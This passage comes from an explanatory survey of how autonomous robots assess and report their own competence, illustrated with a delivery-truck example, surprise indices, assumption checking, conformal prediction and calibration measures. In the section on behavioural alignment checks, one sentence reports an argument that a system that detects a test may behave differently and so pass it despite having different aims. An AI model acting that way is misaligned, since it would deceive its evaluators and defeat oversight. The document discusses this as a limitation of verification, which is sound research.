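The bakery's owner counts a police ticket as a loss of 500, as much as five steps on the road. On one map, speeding always earns one ticket and can save two, four or six steps. The owner would accept a ticket to save six steps, but not to save two or four. Ignoring discounting, the truck makes the same choices whenever its own rewards count a ticket as a loss of between four and six steps. We can test this by asking whether the truck would take a ticket to save four steps and whether it would take one to save six. A truck that counts a ticket as a loss of 450 passes, as it should, because its choices on this map match the owner's. A truck whose rewards leave out tickets fails the first question.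 Asking about two steps would add nothing, since any truck that answers the other two questions correctly also gets that one right.

Brown and colleagues generalize this by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as steps and tickets. Each choice between a best action and a worse one gives an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy, and software can remove the inequalities that follow from others. In a small grid world where a robot had to reach a goal without entering water, two questions were enough.

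Such tests can provably be exact if the robot maximises its own reward, that reward uses the same features as the human's, and the tester can ask for the robot's weights, rewards or values, or for its preferences between whole runs. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, an exact test is impossible, because a robot that picks the right action once might pick another the next time.

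The harder problem is that people can't write down their own reward weights. Brown and colleagues therefore estimated the tester's reward from choices between pairs of runs in a driving simulator, and built the test from that estimate. With simulated testers whose choices followed a known reward, the best tests classified every robot correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a pilot study with real people's choices, accuracy was 72 percent. At that accuracy, an owner would misjudge more than one truck in four, so the test isn't yet reliable enough for a dispatcher.

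Inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward from what someone does, can supply the user's side of the comparison, but many rewards explain the same behaviour. If an owner never speeds on a map where speeding saves at most four steps, the owner's penalty for a ticket might be 401 or 5,000. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Showing that the truck's rewards could explain the owner's driving therefore doesn't establish that they match the owner's.

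A simpler check is to compare behaviour directly. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) uses the close match between a physical robot's path and one a person demonstrated as evidence of alignment. This is good evidence of alignment on the demonstrated route, but much weaker evidence for any other route. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that if a system can behave differently when it detects a test, then systems with different aims can pass the same finite test of behaviour. This is a small worry for a truck with a fixed, readable reward function, but a larger one for software whose aims nobody can inspect.

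### Coverage: is anything missing?

Suppose the dispatcher also cares whether the doughnuts arrive crushed, but the model has no variable for their condition. The software can't distinguish two runs that differ only in this respect, so it will never generate a question about them. The truck can therefore pass a perfect test of correctness even if it crushes the doughnuts.

Israelsen and colleagues knew of no technique for scoring coverage, but they list properties a score should have. It should rise when designers add a relevant variable to the model and fall when they remove one. It should also stay the same when designers rewrite the model in an equivalent form, which is demanding because any task has infinitely many equally good models. The researchers speculate that language models could help by interviewing users about their goals.

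A coverage test needs a complete list of what the user cares about, but a designer who had that list would have put it in the model. Users may not know everything they care about either until something goes wrong, such as a box of doughnuts arriving crushed. The same problem appears in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for software that writes code. The study compares four ways of judging the code, from automatic tests to open-ended evaluation, and finds that the methods closest to what users want are also the hardest to check mechanically.

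Two partial checks exist. Brown and colleagues point to methods by which a robot detects that its features cannot explain a person's choices. If the dispatcher keeps preferring one of two runs with equal steps and no tickets, no weighting of steps and tickets can explain the preference, so a feature must be missing. This works only if someone happens to show the dispatcher two runs that differ in the missing feature.

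The other check is whether logged data satisfy the Markov assumption that every MDP makes. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tests for this. If the gang tends to keep riding in the same direction, its next position depends on its previous position as well as its present one. A test could detect this, and designers could then add the previous position to the state. But such a test finds only omissions that affect prediction. Crushed doughnuts don't change where the truck goes next, so the data would pass even if the model left them out.

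### Learning from a track record

Unlike model validity and solver quality, past experience concerns how the model and the policy work together on real tasks, and it can draw on other tasks and other machines. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices change the gang's habits, so that it either gives up a chase after a fixed number of steps or waits in ambush at places that are hard to escape. The truck's designers may not know about this change, but another truck delivering bread in the same city, or another company's fleet, may already have encountered it. With those records, the truck could lower its confidence on maps with bottlenecks before it was ever captured itself.

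Israelsen and colleagues give no formula for this, but a standard one in statistics is the beta-binomial update. The software treats its predicted success rate as if it came from a number of earlier runs, then adds the real ones. If the prediction p₀ is worth m runs, and the record holds s successes in n runs, the updated rate is

$$p = \frac{m p_0 + s}{m + n}$$

Suppose simulation predicts an 80 percent chance of delivery, and trucks on similar maps have delivered in 9 of 20 runs. Under the dispatcher's usual payoffs, a run is worth approving only if its chance of delivery is above 62.5 percent.

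| Weight of the evidence | Updated chance | Better decision |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction worth 10 runs, each real run counted in full | 17/30 = 57% | Cancel |
| Prediction worth 100 runs, each real run counted in full | 89/120 = 74% | Approve |
| Prediction worth 10 runs, each real run counted as a quarter | 10.25/15 = 68% | Approve |

The third row might suit records from another city or a different kind of truck. The outcome depends on the weights, and setting them is the unsolved part of this factor. Engineers could choose the weights that would best have predicted earlier runs, but a new fleet has few earlier runs to test them on.

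A track record can also correct the other factors. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that it could override solver quality or model validity, which rely more on the machine's own predictions, and that software could learn from past gaps between predicted and computed scores. A track record could also help locate a fault. If the steering log fits the model but captures are far more common than predicted, the fault is more likely to be in the part of the model that describes the gang.

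Records of past runs are biased because they include only the runs that dispatchers approved, and so contain little about the kinds of map on which dispatchers usually cancel the run. They also go out of date when engineers replace the planner, because the old captures come from a truck that chose its turns differently. The log of transitions is less affected, since it shows what follows an action whichever planner chose it.

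## Reassessing competence while the task is under way

A forecast made at the depot can go out of date during the run. The truck adds to its log as it drives, so its software can revise the forecast before the run is over.

Events during a task can settle an uncertainty that the model already included. Suppose the gang is equally likely to ride north or south from the first crossroads. In simulation, the truck delivers 95 percent of the time if the gang goes north and 45 percent if it goes south, so the forecast chance of delivery is 70 percent. With the usual payoffs, approving the run loses two points on average and cancelling loses five, so the dispatcher approves. If the gang then goes south, continuing loses 12 points on average, and the dispatcher should recall the truck if that still loses only five.

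Something the model left out can also happen, such as a bridge closing. No simulated run included the closure, so the 70 percent describes a different situation from the one the truck now faces.

### Three schedules

The software can keep its first forecast for the whole run, make a new one at fixed intervals, or make a new one only when observations contradict the model. Computing time is the main reason not to update constantly. In the simulated trials that Conlon and colleagues published in 2024, checking one observation against a stored prediction took 0.003 seconds on average, while making a new forecast took the 46 seconds already mentioned. The table applies these averages to a 60-second drive.

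| Schedule | New forecasts | Computing time | How long a report can stay out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | None | The whole drive |
| Every second | 60 | About 46 minutes | One second |
| Every 20 seconds | 2 | About 1.5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| When observations contradict the model (here, twice) | 2 | About 1.5 minutes | Until the model fails a check |

The last column leaves out computing time. Israelsen and colleagues note that a forecast takes more computation with more simulated runs and more steps in each, so a forecast near the end of a task should need less computation than one at the start.

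### The event-triggered method

Conlon and colleagues call their method event-triggered generalized outcome assessment. It works as follows:

1. Before the task, the software simulates it several times from the starting state and stores the predicted spread of states for each time step.
2. It computes the outcome score from these runs and reports it to the operator.
3. At each time step during the task, it observes the actual state and looks up the prediction for that step.
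4. It computes a surprise index for each quantity the designer has chosen to monitor, such as the robot's position along each axis, and takes the lowest.
5. If the lowest index is below a threshold, the software simulates the rest of the task from the current state, replaces the stored predictions, and reports a new score.
6. Otherwise, the last report stands.

The check detects that something has changed but not whether the change matters for the task, so the method then runs a full simulation. Other monitors stop after detecting a change. Conlon and colleagues cite work by Ramesh and colleagues that tracks a robot's "vitals", which can reveal that the robot is deteriorating but not whether it will still reach its goal.

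### The surprise index

The surprise index of an observation is the total probability, according to the model, of all outcomes no likelier than the one observed:

$$SI(e) = \sum_{i:\,p(i)\le p(e)} p(i)$$

The surprise index runs from 0 to 1, and despite its name, a low value means a big surprise. Suppose the model predicts that the gang will be in one of four cells of a map, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If the truck's sensors find the gang in the third cell, the index is the probability of that cell plus that of the less likely one, or 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

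The Colorado papers define the index slightly differently, by counting only outcomes that are strictly less likely than the observed one.

| Cell | Predicted probability | Index, counting the observed cell | Index, counting only less likely cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With a threshold of 0.1, finding the gang in the third cell would trigger a new forecast under the strict version but not under the other. The strict version also gives a misleading result when all outcomes are equally likely. Whichever way the gang rides from the crossroads, no outcome is less likely, so the index is 0, which indicates the greatest possible surprise. The version that counts the observed outcome gives 1.

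The difference disappears when the prediction is a bell curve, as in the 2024 trials. The index is then a two-sided p-value, the probability of a reading at least as far from the average as the observed one. It is 0.32 for a reading one standard deviation away, 0.05 for two and 0.003 for three.

### Choosing the threshold

If the model is exactly right and its prediction is a bell curve, the probability that a single reading's index falls below the threshold equals the threshold. A threshold of 0.05 therefore gives a false alarm on one check in twenty. The table shows the effect for one quantity checked every second for a minute. The last column assumes a predicted standard deviation of one metre.

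| Threshold | Expected false alarms in 60 checks | Error in position that triggers a new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 2.0 m |
| 0.1 | 6 | 1.6 m |
| 0.5 | 30 | 0.7 m |
| 0.9 | 54 | 0.1 m |

Monitoring more quantities raises the number of false alarms. With three independent quantities and a threshold of 0.05, the lowest index falls below the threshold on 14 percent of checks. At one check a second, that would be nearly nine false alarms a minute if successive readings were also independent, though positions a second apart usually aren't.

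In the trials that compared thresholds, Conlon and colleagues set a minimum of one metre on the predicted spread, because the ten simulated runs might otherwise have been so alike that an error of a centimetre would have triggered a new forecast. As a result, at a threshold of 0.05, the robot could be almost two metres from its predicted position in a 4 by 10 metre test area without triggering a new forecast.

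Making each new forecast from the robot's actual position limits how well the method detects slow drift. Suppose a robot always drives a little slower than its model predicts. When it is two metres behind, the software makes a new forecast. If the model still contains the wrong speed, the lag starts again from zero, and the robot can fall another two metres behind before the next update. Every report will be too optimistic about the rest of the drive.

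Drift is even harder to detect in readings that don't accumulate. Suppose the model predicts that a truck will take 40 seconds per block, with a standard deviation of four seconds, and the truck takes 46 seconds on each of ten blocks. Each reading is 1.5 standard deviations above the prediction and has an index of 0.13, so none would trigger a new forecast. But ten such readings in a row would be very unlikely if the model were accurate.

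Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, showed how to compute one index for a whole sequence of readings when the predictions are jointly Gaussian:

$$SI = 1 - F\big((y-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(y-\mu)\big)$$

Here y is the list of readings, μ is the list of predicted averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the readings. F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per reading. If the ten block times are independent, the quantity in brackets is 10 × 1.5² = 22.5 and the index is 0.013, well below a threshold of 0.05.

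Ratheesh and colleagues checked their formula against a brute-force calculation for a simulated positioning sensor, and the results agreed well. They then applied it to software trained by reinforcement learning to keep a spacecraft on its orbit in the Sun–Earth system. Training rewards can show that such software has learned its task, but may not reveal problems during a flight, such as a misfiring thruster. The index showed how closely the spacecraft followed the required orbit.

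No threshold solves the problem at the crossroads. The model gave the gang a 50 percent chance of going south, so when it does, the index is 1 and the software makes no new forecast, even though the chance of delivery has just dropped from 70 to 45 percent. A dispatcher needs to know when the odds change, but an event trigger responds only when events contradict the model. Updating at fixed intervals would catch this change.

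The right threshold also depends on the mission. Conlon and colleagues suggest a high threshold for a Mars rover, so that it reassesses early and often, and a lower one for a food delivery robot, so that it doesn't keep stopping to reassess.

### Results in simulation and on a robot

The 2024 article first tested whether the index responds to surprises. A simulated robot drove through an area that halved its speed and made its movement erratic. In 20 runs where the model included this area, the index's lowest value averaged 0.88. When the model omitted the area, the average was 0.16, and when an unexpected wall blocked the path, it was 0.08.

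The researchers repeated the test on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot, with sandbags as the rough area and a cardboard box as the obstacle. The index averaged 0.91 when the model included the sandbags, 0.60 when the sandbags were unexpected, and 0.26 with the box. The order was the same as in simulation, but both surprises lowered the index by less. With an average of 0.60, it is unclear whether the unexpected sandbags would ever have triggered a new forecast at a threshold of 0.05.

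The averages of 0.88 and 0.91 are surprisingly high. If the model's predictions had matched reality exactly, the index of each reading would have averaged 0.5, and the lowest index of several readings would have averaged less. The predicted spread must have been wider than the real one, perhaps because of the one-metre minimum. The wider spread makes false alarms rarer but small problems harder to detect.

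Another simulation tested the full method. The robot reached the rough area after about 20 seconds and an unexpected wall after about 40. The researchers made a new forecast at every time step and used it as the standard of accuracy. They then measured how far the event-triggered reports differed from that standard at seven thresholds from 0 to 1.

- **Threshold 0:** The software made exactly one forecast, before the start, and so kept reporting high confidence even after the wall had blocked the robot.
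- **Threshold 1:** The software behaved much as if it updated at every step.
- **In between:** Higher thresholds triggered more forecasts. The error fell as the threshold rose (a correlation of −0.75), and the share of time spent on assessment increased (0.86).

Conlon and colleagues concluded that a threshold near zero was a good compromise, and chose 0.05 for a later demonstration.

These results show that a few well-timed forecasts can replace constant ones. They don't show that the forecasts were right, because the standard of accuracy came from the same simulator. They also don't show that event triggering is better than updating at longer fixed intervals, such as every 20 seconds, which would have needed about as much computation in this scenario.

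Updating improved results for a simulated delivery robot that Conlon and colleagues described in 2023. The robot chose among three destinations by their scores. In one version of the test, the craters and dust zones moved after ten time steps, and the robot was not notified. The software monitored how many of each the robot could detect within ten squares and rescored the destinations whenever the index for either count was below 0.05. Over 100 attempts, this robot made significantly more deliveries than one that kept its first choice and one that chose at random. When the obstacles did not move, updating made no difference, as expected.

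Another test changed the difficulty of a single route by adding or removing obstacles at steps 10 and 30. The robot's confidence fell when the route became harder and rose when it became easier. A rise in confidence may also be useful to a supervisor, since a robot that is doing better than expected can work with less supervision.

What a robot monitors affects how early the warning comes. The 2023 robot could reassess as soon as it detected an unexpected crater, before driving into it. The 2024 robot monitored only its own position, so an obstacle triggered a new forecast only after the robot had stopped and fallen behind its predicted position.

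### Cheaper updates

In 2022, McGinley explored a way to reduce the computation required. According to Israelsen and colleagues, the method uses Approximate Bayesian Computation to reuse earlier simulations and add to them. In general, this technique keeps the simulated runs that resemble the actual observations and discards the rest.

Suppose the truck's software stored 1,000 simulated runs before departure, and the gang went south in 500 of them. The truck delivered in 225 of those 500, or 45 percent. When the real gang goes south, the software can report 45 percent almost at once, without a new simulation. But if a bridge closes and no stored run includes a closed bridge, the software has no runs to reuse. Reusing old runs would complement an event trigger, because it works best for changes the model anticipated. Conlon and colleagues consider it an open question whether McGinley's approach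 will work on physical robots in changing surroundings.

Software can also update a forecast without simulation. Cao et al. (2023) track whether the assumptions behind a robot's decisions still hold, and predict its chance of success in real time from past experience with similar violations. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich train a second model to correct such predictions.

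More recent work extends run-time checking beyond robots. *Surprise! Surprise! Learn and Adapt* (Samin, Walton and Bencomo, 2025) applies a measure of surprise to software that reconfigures itself, with a computer network as the example. The software compares the effects it assumed its changes would have with those it observes, then adjusts its later decisions. This improves the software's behavior but does not give an operator a forecast. Sequential tests, such as the 2026 test of MDP structure described earlier, which updates its evidence at every step, could also improve run-time checking. They limit false alarms over a whole series of checks, while a fixed threshold limits them only for each check.

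### After a low report

Conlon and colleagues demonstrated a takeover with the physical robot in ten short drives. Someone placed a box in the robot's path, and the robot stopped because it could not steer around obstacles by itself. It used its camera to identify the box from printed markers and added the box to the simulator. As the robot's predicted position moved ahead of its real one, the index fell below 0.05 and the software made a new forecast.

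The robot then reported "very bad confidence" in reaching the goal within 100 seconds. The supervisor drove it around the box by remote control and handed control back. After another assessment, the robot reported "very good confidence". The supervisor let it continue, and it reached the goal. The demonstration shows that the method can work on a physical robot, but not how other operators would respond, because Conlon played the supervisor.

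The time limit in the demonstration included time spent on assessment, so a robot that reassesses too often can cause the delay it is supposed to predict. Waiting was harmless for a robot parked in front of a box, but a truck being chased by a gang may not have 46 seconds to spare. The operator's screen helped by showing the surprise index as well as the outcome score, so a supervisor could see that the model no longer fitted before the new score was ready. The supervisor could also request a new assessment at any time.

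A takeover makes sense only if a person is likely to do better. Suppose the truck's chance of delivering its load has dropped to 45 percent and a remote driver would have an 80 percent chance. Taking over gains two points on average, recalling the truck loses five, and letting it continue loses 12. If the only bridge is closed, the remote driver can't deliver the load either, so the dispatcher should recall the truck. The outcome score does not distinguish these cases because it covers only what the machine can do by itself.

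Conlon and colleagues suggest that a report of "fair" confidence could prompt a milder response, with the supervisor watching more closely but not taking control. In some systems, the robot can start the change in autonomy itself by asking for help or handing over control. The 2023 delivery robot headed for another destination on its own.

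## Other methods of competence self-assessment

The scores described so far come mostly from simulating a system's own policy. Other groups predict success from records of past runs or from a description of what each action requires. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) sorts the field into test-based, learning-based and knowledge-based methods. With these methods, respectively, a delivery truck could simulate a route and score the results, learn from logged routes to predict a new one, or work out from its fuel and the distance whether it can arrive. Many methods mix these approaches. Solver quality, for example, uses both simulated runs and a surrogate model that learns from earlier tasks.

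### Checking the planner's assumptions

*A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced assumption-alignment tracking (AAT), the method mentioned earlier for predicting a robot's success from whether the assumptions it relies on hold. For example, a truck's route planner may assume that its map is current and that the truck can reach its normal speed.

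The method was tested on a simulated robot that had to drive to its charger, guided by an overhead camera. Three programs, called generators, controlled the robot.

| Generator | What it does | Some of its assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Turns camera images into a map | The images are current and have little noise; only the robot is blue and only the charger is red |
| Planner | Finds a path to the charger | Nothing else moves; a path turns up within 1,500 search steps |
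| Controller | Drives the wheels | The robot moves straight and at the expected speed |

An alignment checker is a small program that tests whether an assumption holds. The designers wrote one for every assumption except the camera's position, which was too hard to check. Other checkers test the generators' output, for example by checking whether the map stays consistent from one image to the next. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023) generalized the method in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* and added progress checkers, which measure results such as average speed and distance covered.

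The prediction works as follows:

1. The planner estimates the remaining time C, assuming that nothing is wrong.
2. The software searches its records of past runs for the moments when the checkers gave the most similar readings.
3. For each of those moments, it looks up η, the time the rest of that run took divided by the time the planner had estimated.
4. It predicts a total time from each η, where t is the time already spent:

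$$\hat{T} = t + C\,\eta$$

5. The chance of success is the share of these predictions that meet the time limit, with closer matches counting more.

Suppose a truck has driven for 10 minutes, its planner estimates 20 more, and a hospital needs the load within 40 minutes of departure. The road is full of potholes, and the speed checker reports a violation. In the five most similar recorded moments, η, the ratio of actual to estimated remaining time, was 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5, which gives predicted totals of 30, 34, 38, 46 and 60 minutes. If all five count equally, the chance of arriving on time is 60 percent. The planner's estimate alone would put the arrival ten minutes before the deadline.

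### Results on three robots

Gautam and colleagues ran the charger robot 41 times in each of four mazes while they disturbed its camera and wheels. The robot took longer when the checkers detected more violations per unit of time, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. The software learned from two of the mazes and predicted results in the other two.

Cao and colleagues added two robots: a simulated one that planned its way through a grid maze with a partly wrong model of its world, and a physical Sawyer robot arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. The researchers trained the software on 30 runs of the arm, 20 of them with altered camera settings, and tested it on 30 more.

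Discrimination, which is how well the predictions separate successes from failures, was measured by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. With both kinds of checker, discrimination was high for all three robots by halfway through the allotted time. Alignment checkers gave useful predictions earlier than progress checkers, especially for the charger robot and the arm, whose cameras showed the whole scene at once.

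Predictions that separate successes from failures can still give the wrong probabilities. In their later work on correcting these predictions, Cao and colleagues found that the stated probabilities differed from actual success rates by an average of 9.2 percentage points for the charger robot and 24.4 for the arm. If a prediction were 24 points too high, a run with a 50 percent chance of success would appear to have a 74 percent chance, and a dispatcher with the usual payoffs would wrongly approve it. A standard statistical correction, fitted to additional runs, reduced the average errors to 0.7 and 1.8 points.

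Sudden changes revealed the weaknesses of each kind of checker:

- **Camera noise:** When noise began 60 seconds into a run, predictions from alignment checkers fell immediately. Predictions from progress checkers stayed high for a long time because the robot had done well until then.
- **Wheel damage:** The robot began to drive in circles. The alignment checkers detected violations, but the software kept predicting success for some time, because the damage was worse than anything in its records.
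- **Moving blocks:** A person moved each block as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects malfunctioned, so the alignment checkers alone led to a prediction of success. Predictions that included progress checkers turned pessimistic within 30 to 40 seconds.

AAT also takes a lot of work. The charger robot's generators needed about 1,100 lines of code, and the self-assessment needed over 2,700. Designers may be able to leave out many checkers, since every subset the researchers tried discriminated well after a tenth of the run. The sensor checkers were particularly useful for the effort they took. But the researchers disturbed only the camera and the wheels, so this result may not hold for robots that face other kinds of problems.

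### Asking a robot what it can do

Frasca and colleagues gave their question-answering robot a library of actions. Each entry lists the action's steps, its probability of success, and three kinds of condition. For pouring, the cup must be full beforehand (a pre-condition), the robot must hold the cup throughout (an operating condition), and the cup is empty afterwards (a post-condition).

When someone asks "Can you do this?", the software searches for an action whose post-conditions match the goal, then checks that the robot can perform each step. It reports the stored probability of success, such as 0.9 for the Nao robot's dance. If no probability is stored, it multiplies the probabilities of the steps, counting any untried basic movement as 0.5. If all seven steps of the dance were untried, the software would predict a less than 1 percent chance of success, however easy the movements were.

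During the task, the software records each step and whether it succeeded, so the robot can answer questions about its progress. Afterwards, the robot can use this record to explain a failure and update its probabilities. In the demonstration, the probability for the dance rose from 0.9 to 0.917. The beta-binomial update described earlier gives the same result if 0.9 has the weight of five runs and the robot adds one success.

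Multiplying the success probabilities of a task's steps is misleading when a failed step does not stop the task, or causes trouble only later. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022) therefore simulates the task step by step. For each action, the software checks the pre-conditions, draws a result and a duration from past attempts, and updates the simulated situation.

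Suppose a robot has to carry a caddy, a small tray for parts, to a desk. If the caddy slips from its gripper, the robot can still drive to the desk, because driving does not require holding anything. The task fails only when the robot tries to put the caddy down. If the robot picks up the caddy but fails to raise its arm, the task can still succeed, because no later step requires a raised arm. Multiplying the steps' success probabilities would count this as a failure.

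Frasca and Scheutz tested the method on a Fetch robot, which practised fetching each of several parts 25 times and filling a caddy 25 times. They then compared 15 simulated runs of each task with 15 real ones. The simulation accurately predicted the success rate for fetching a large gear and correctly identified picking up the gear as the step most likely to fail. Its predicted times for filling and delivering a caddy were much less accurate. It also did not predict one kind of failure, in which the real robot's software could not find a way for the arm to grasp the caddy. Fifteen runs are too few to establish a success rate precisely. For example, 12 successes in 15 runs are compatible with true rates from about 52 to 96 percent.

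The library makes it easier to transfer experience to new settings. If someone removes all the small gears from the room, the estimate for fetching a large gear still applies, because it depends only on the conditions listed for that action. But the simulation will miss any effect that the conditions leave out. Frasca and Scheutz give the example of a lowered arm that interferes with driving. Unless a designer adds "arm raised" to the conditions for driving, the robot will not predict the problem.

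### Intervals with a guarantee

Guyer and Dietterich (2022), in *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, want a system to alert its user whenever its chance of reaching a target falls below an agreed level, such as 99 percent. The target is a range for a quantity such as the total reward by a fixed time. Their method uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that corrects a model's predictions with data the model has not learned from. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the standard version. Guyer and Dietterich's version produces an interval for a run's total reward as follows:

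1. A model learns from past runs to predict the whole distribution of total reward from the current state.
2. The software takes n other runs of the same policy, called calibration runs. For each, it finds the percentile of the model's prediction at which the actual total y fell. It then measures how far this was from the middle, where F is the predicted probability of a total of y or less:

$$S = \left|\tfrac{1}{2} - F(y)\right|$$

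3. It sorts these distances and picks the one at position (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up, where δ is the acceptable chance of error.
4. For a new run, the interval extends that distance on each side of the middle of the model's prediction.

With 99 calibration runs and δ = 0.1, the software picks the 90th smallest distance. If that distance is 0.47, the interval runs from the 3rd to the 97th percentile of the model's prediction. The model's own 90 percent interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, would be slightly too narrow.

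The interval I contains the new run's total with a probability that satisfies

$$1-\delta \;\le\; P(y \in I) \;\le\; 1-\delta+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This holds even if the model is poor, although a poor model will usually give wide intervals. It requires the new run and the calibration runs to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the runs is equally likely. The new run's distance is then equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

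A dispatcher usually wants the reverse calculation, from a target to a probability. The corrected probability of a total below y is

$$F_{\text{cal}}(y) = \frac{m}{n+1} + \frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

where m is the number of calibration runs that fell below the percentile the model assigns to y. Suppose the model gives a truck a 30 percent chance of failing to break even. If its predictions were accurate, about 30 of the 99 calibration runs would have fallen below its 30th percentile, but 44 did. The corrected chance of failing to break even is 44.5 percent, so the chance of success is about 55 percent instead of 70. If breaking even means a delivery, the dispatcher should cancel the run instead of approving it.

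Guyer and Dietterich tested the method on the computer game StarCraft II and on a model of invasive species management, and found its probabilities well calibrated in both. A later section covers the use of conformal prediction in planners built on language models.

The guarantee covers the average over all runs, not each kind of run. If half the maps are easy and half are hard, intervals that are right every time on easy maps and 80 percent of the time on hard ones still meet a 90 percent guarantee. For the reverse calculation, the guarantee applies to targets drawn at random from the range of actual results, not to whichever target a user picks. It no longer holds if the gang buys faster motorcycles after the calibration runs, because the new run then comes from different conditions.

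*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that standard conformal prediction needs adapting for predictions over time, as when a system checks itself repeatedly during a run. The simplest way is to divide the permitted error among the steps. For all 20 intervals in a 20-step run to be right with 90 percent probability, each would have to be right 99.5 percent of the time, which requires at least 199 calibration runs. More sophisticated methods give narrower intervals.

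### Comparing the methods

The factorized approach has working methods for only some of its five factors, so the table compares the other methods with outcome assessment and solver quality.

| Method | What it needs in advance | What it can tell a user | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment and solver quality | A simulator, a competence standard and a trusted solver | How the likely results compare with the standard, and whether a stronger planner would do better | Errors in the simulator |
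| Assumption-alignment tracking | Checkers, and past runs that include failures | The chance of finishing on time, and which assumptions have failed | Problems that are missing from both the checkers and the records |
| Frasca and Scheutz's simulation | Conditions for every action, and practice runs | The chance of success, the expected time and the step most likely to fail | Effects that the conditions leave out |
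| Conformal prediction | Past runs of the same policy in the same conditions | A range for the total reward, or the chance of reaching a target | Changes since the calibration runs, and poor accuracy on particular kinds of run |

Outcome assessment is the most useful method for a task that nobody has tried, because it needs a model but no past runs. Conformal prediction offers the strongest guarantee but doesn't explain its results, so a dispatcher who learns that the chance of delivery is 55 percent can't tell whether to wait, replan or cancel. Assumption-alignment tracking (AAT) can point to a likely cause, such as a noisy camera. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) proposes using it to explain a robot's behaviour to people.

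In 2023, Cao and colleagues criticized the factorized approach for lacking a systematic way to identify and combine all the relevant factors. They also classed it as using only progress checkers. This fits outcome assessment and solver quality, but model validity is meant to check the system's assumptions directly.

Israelsen and colleagues object to listing assumptions because the number behind an algorithm can be "staggeringly large". Cao and colleagues accept that identifying every assumption may be infeasible, and rely on progress checkers to catch the effects of those they missed.

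But a simulator also contains assumptions, listed or not, and a wrong one, such as a gang that rides too slowly, distorts every run. Even an incomplete set of checkers might include one for the gang's speed. The objection shows that no list of assumptions will be complete, but that is not a reason to prefer a simulator.

Records of real runs avoid part of the problem because they include the effects of assumptions that nobody wrote down. If the gang has always ridden faster than the designers assumed, the captures in the calibration runs already reflect that speed, and conformal prediction will correct for the error. This correction isn't available for a truck that is new to the city, because it has no such records.

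## Checking self-reports against actual performance

The result of a single delivery cannot show whether a forecast of a 70 percent chance of success was right. Engineers have to record a forecast before each of many runs and compare the forecasts with the results. Ten runs are usually too few, because a robot with a true success rate of 90 percent still has about a 7 percent chance of failing at least three of them.

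### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 70 percent of runs with a 70 percent forecast should succeed. Engineers can check this by grouping similar forecasts and plotting each group's success rate against its average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal of this plot, called a calibration curve. The expected calibration error is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by group size.

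The area under the ROC curve measures discrimination, which depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving every forecast would leave discrimination unchanged but ruin calibration.

The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast f, from 0 to 1, and the outcome o, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(f_n - o_n)^2$$

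Lower scores are better. Suppose a robot succeeds 70 percent of the time and always reports 0.9. The squared error is 0.01 in 70 percent of runs and 0.81 in the rest, so the score is 0.25. If the robot reports 0.7 instead, the score is 0.21. In general, a robot with success rate p that always reports f has an expected score of

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the penalty for a wrong report, here 0.2² = 0.04, and it is zero only when f equals p. Designers therefore can't improve the score by making the robot overstate its competence. The second term depends on how unpredictable the results are.

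A robot that always fails and always reports a 0 percent chance of success has a perfect Brier score of 0. It scores better than a robot that succeeds 70 percent of the time and reports this correctly, even though the second robot is more useful. A buyer therefore needs to know the success rate as well.

The earlier mix of maps, half with a 90 percent chance of delivery and half with 30 percent, shows how the measures differ. The dispatcher approves runs with more than a 62.5 percent chance of delivery.

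| Forecast on easy maps | Forecast on hard maps | Area under ROC curve | Brier score | Dispatcher's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.24 | Cancels every run |
| 60% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.22 | Cancels every run |
| 90% | 30% | 0.81 | 0.15 | Approves the easy maps only |

The constant forecast of 60 percent is calibrated but doesn't discriminate. The forecasts of 60 and 10 percent discriminate as well as the correct ones but are too low. Engineers can fix them with a standard statistical correction, fitted to past runs, that replaces 60 with 90 and 10 with 30. No such correction can fix the constant forecast, because it gives runs with the same forecast the same new value. Cao and colleagues went beyond these corrections with their second model, which uses four inputs. It matched the standard methods on calibration and also discriminated very well, even when the original predictions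 did much worse.

None of these measures applies directly to the outcome score, which is not a probability. Engineers can instead test the share of simulated runs that meet the threshold.

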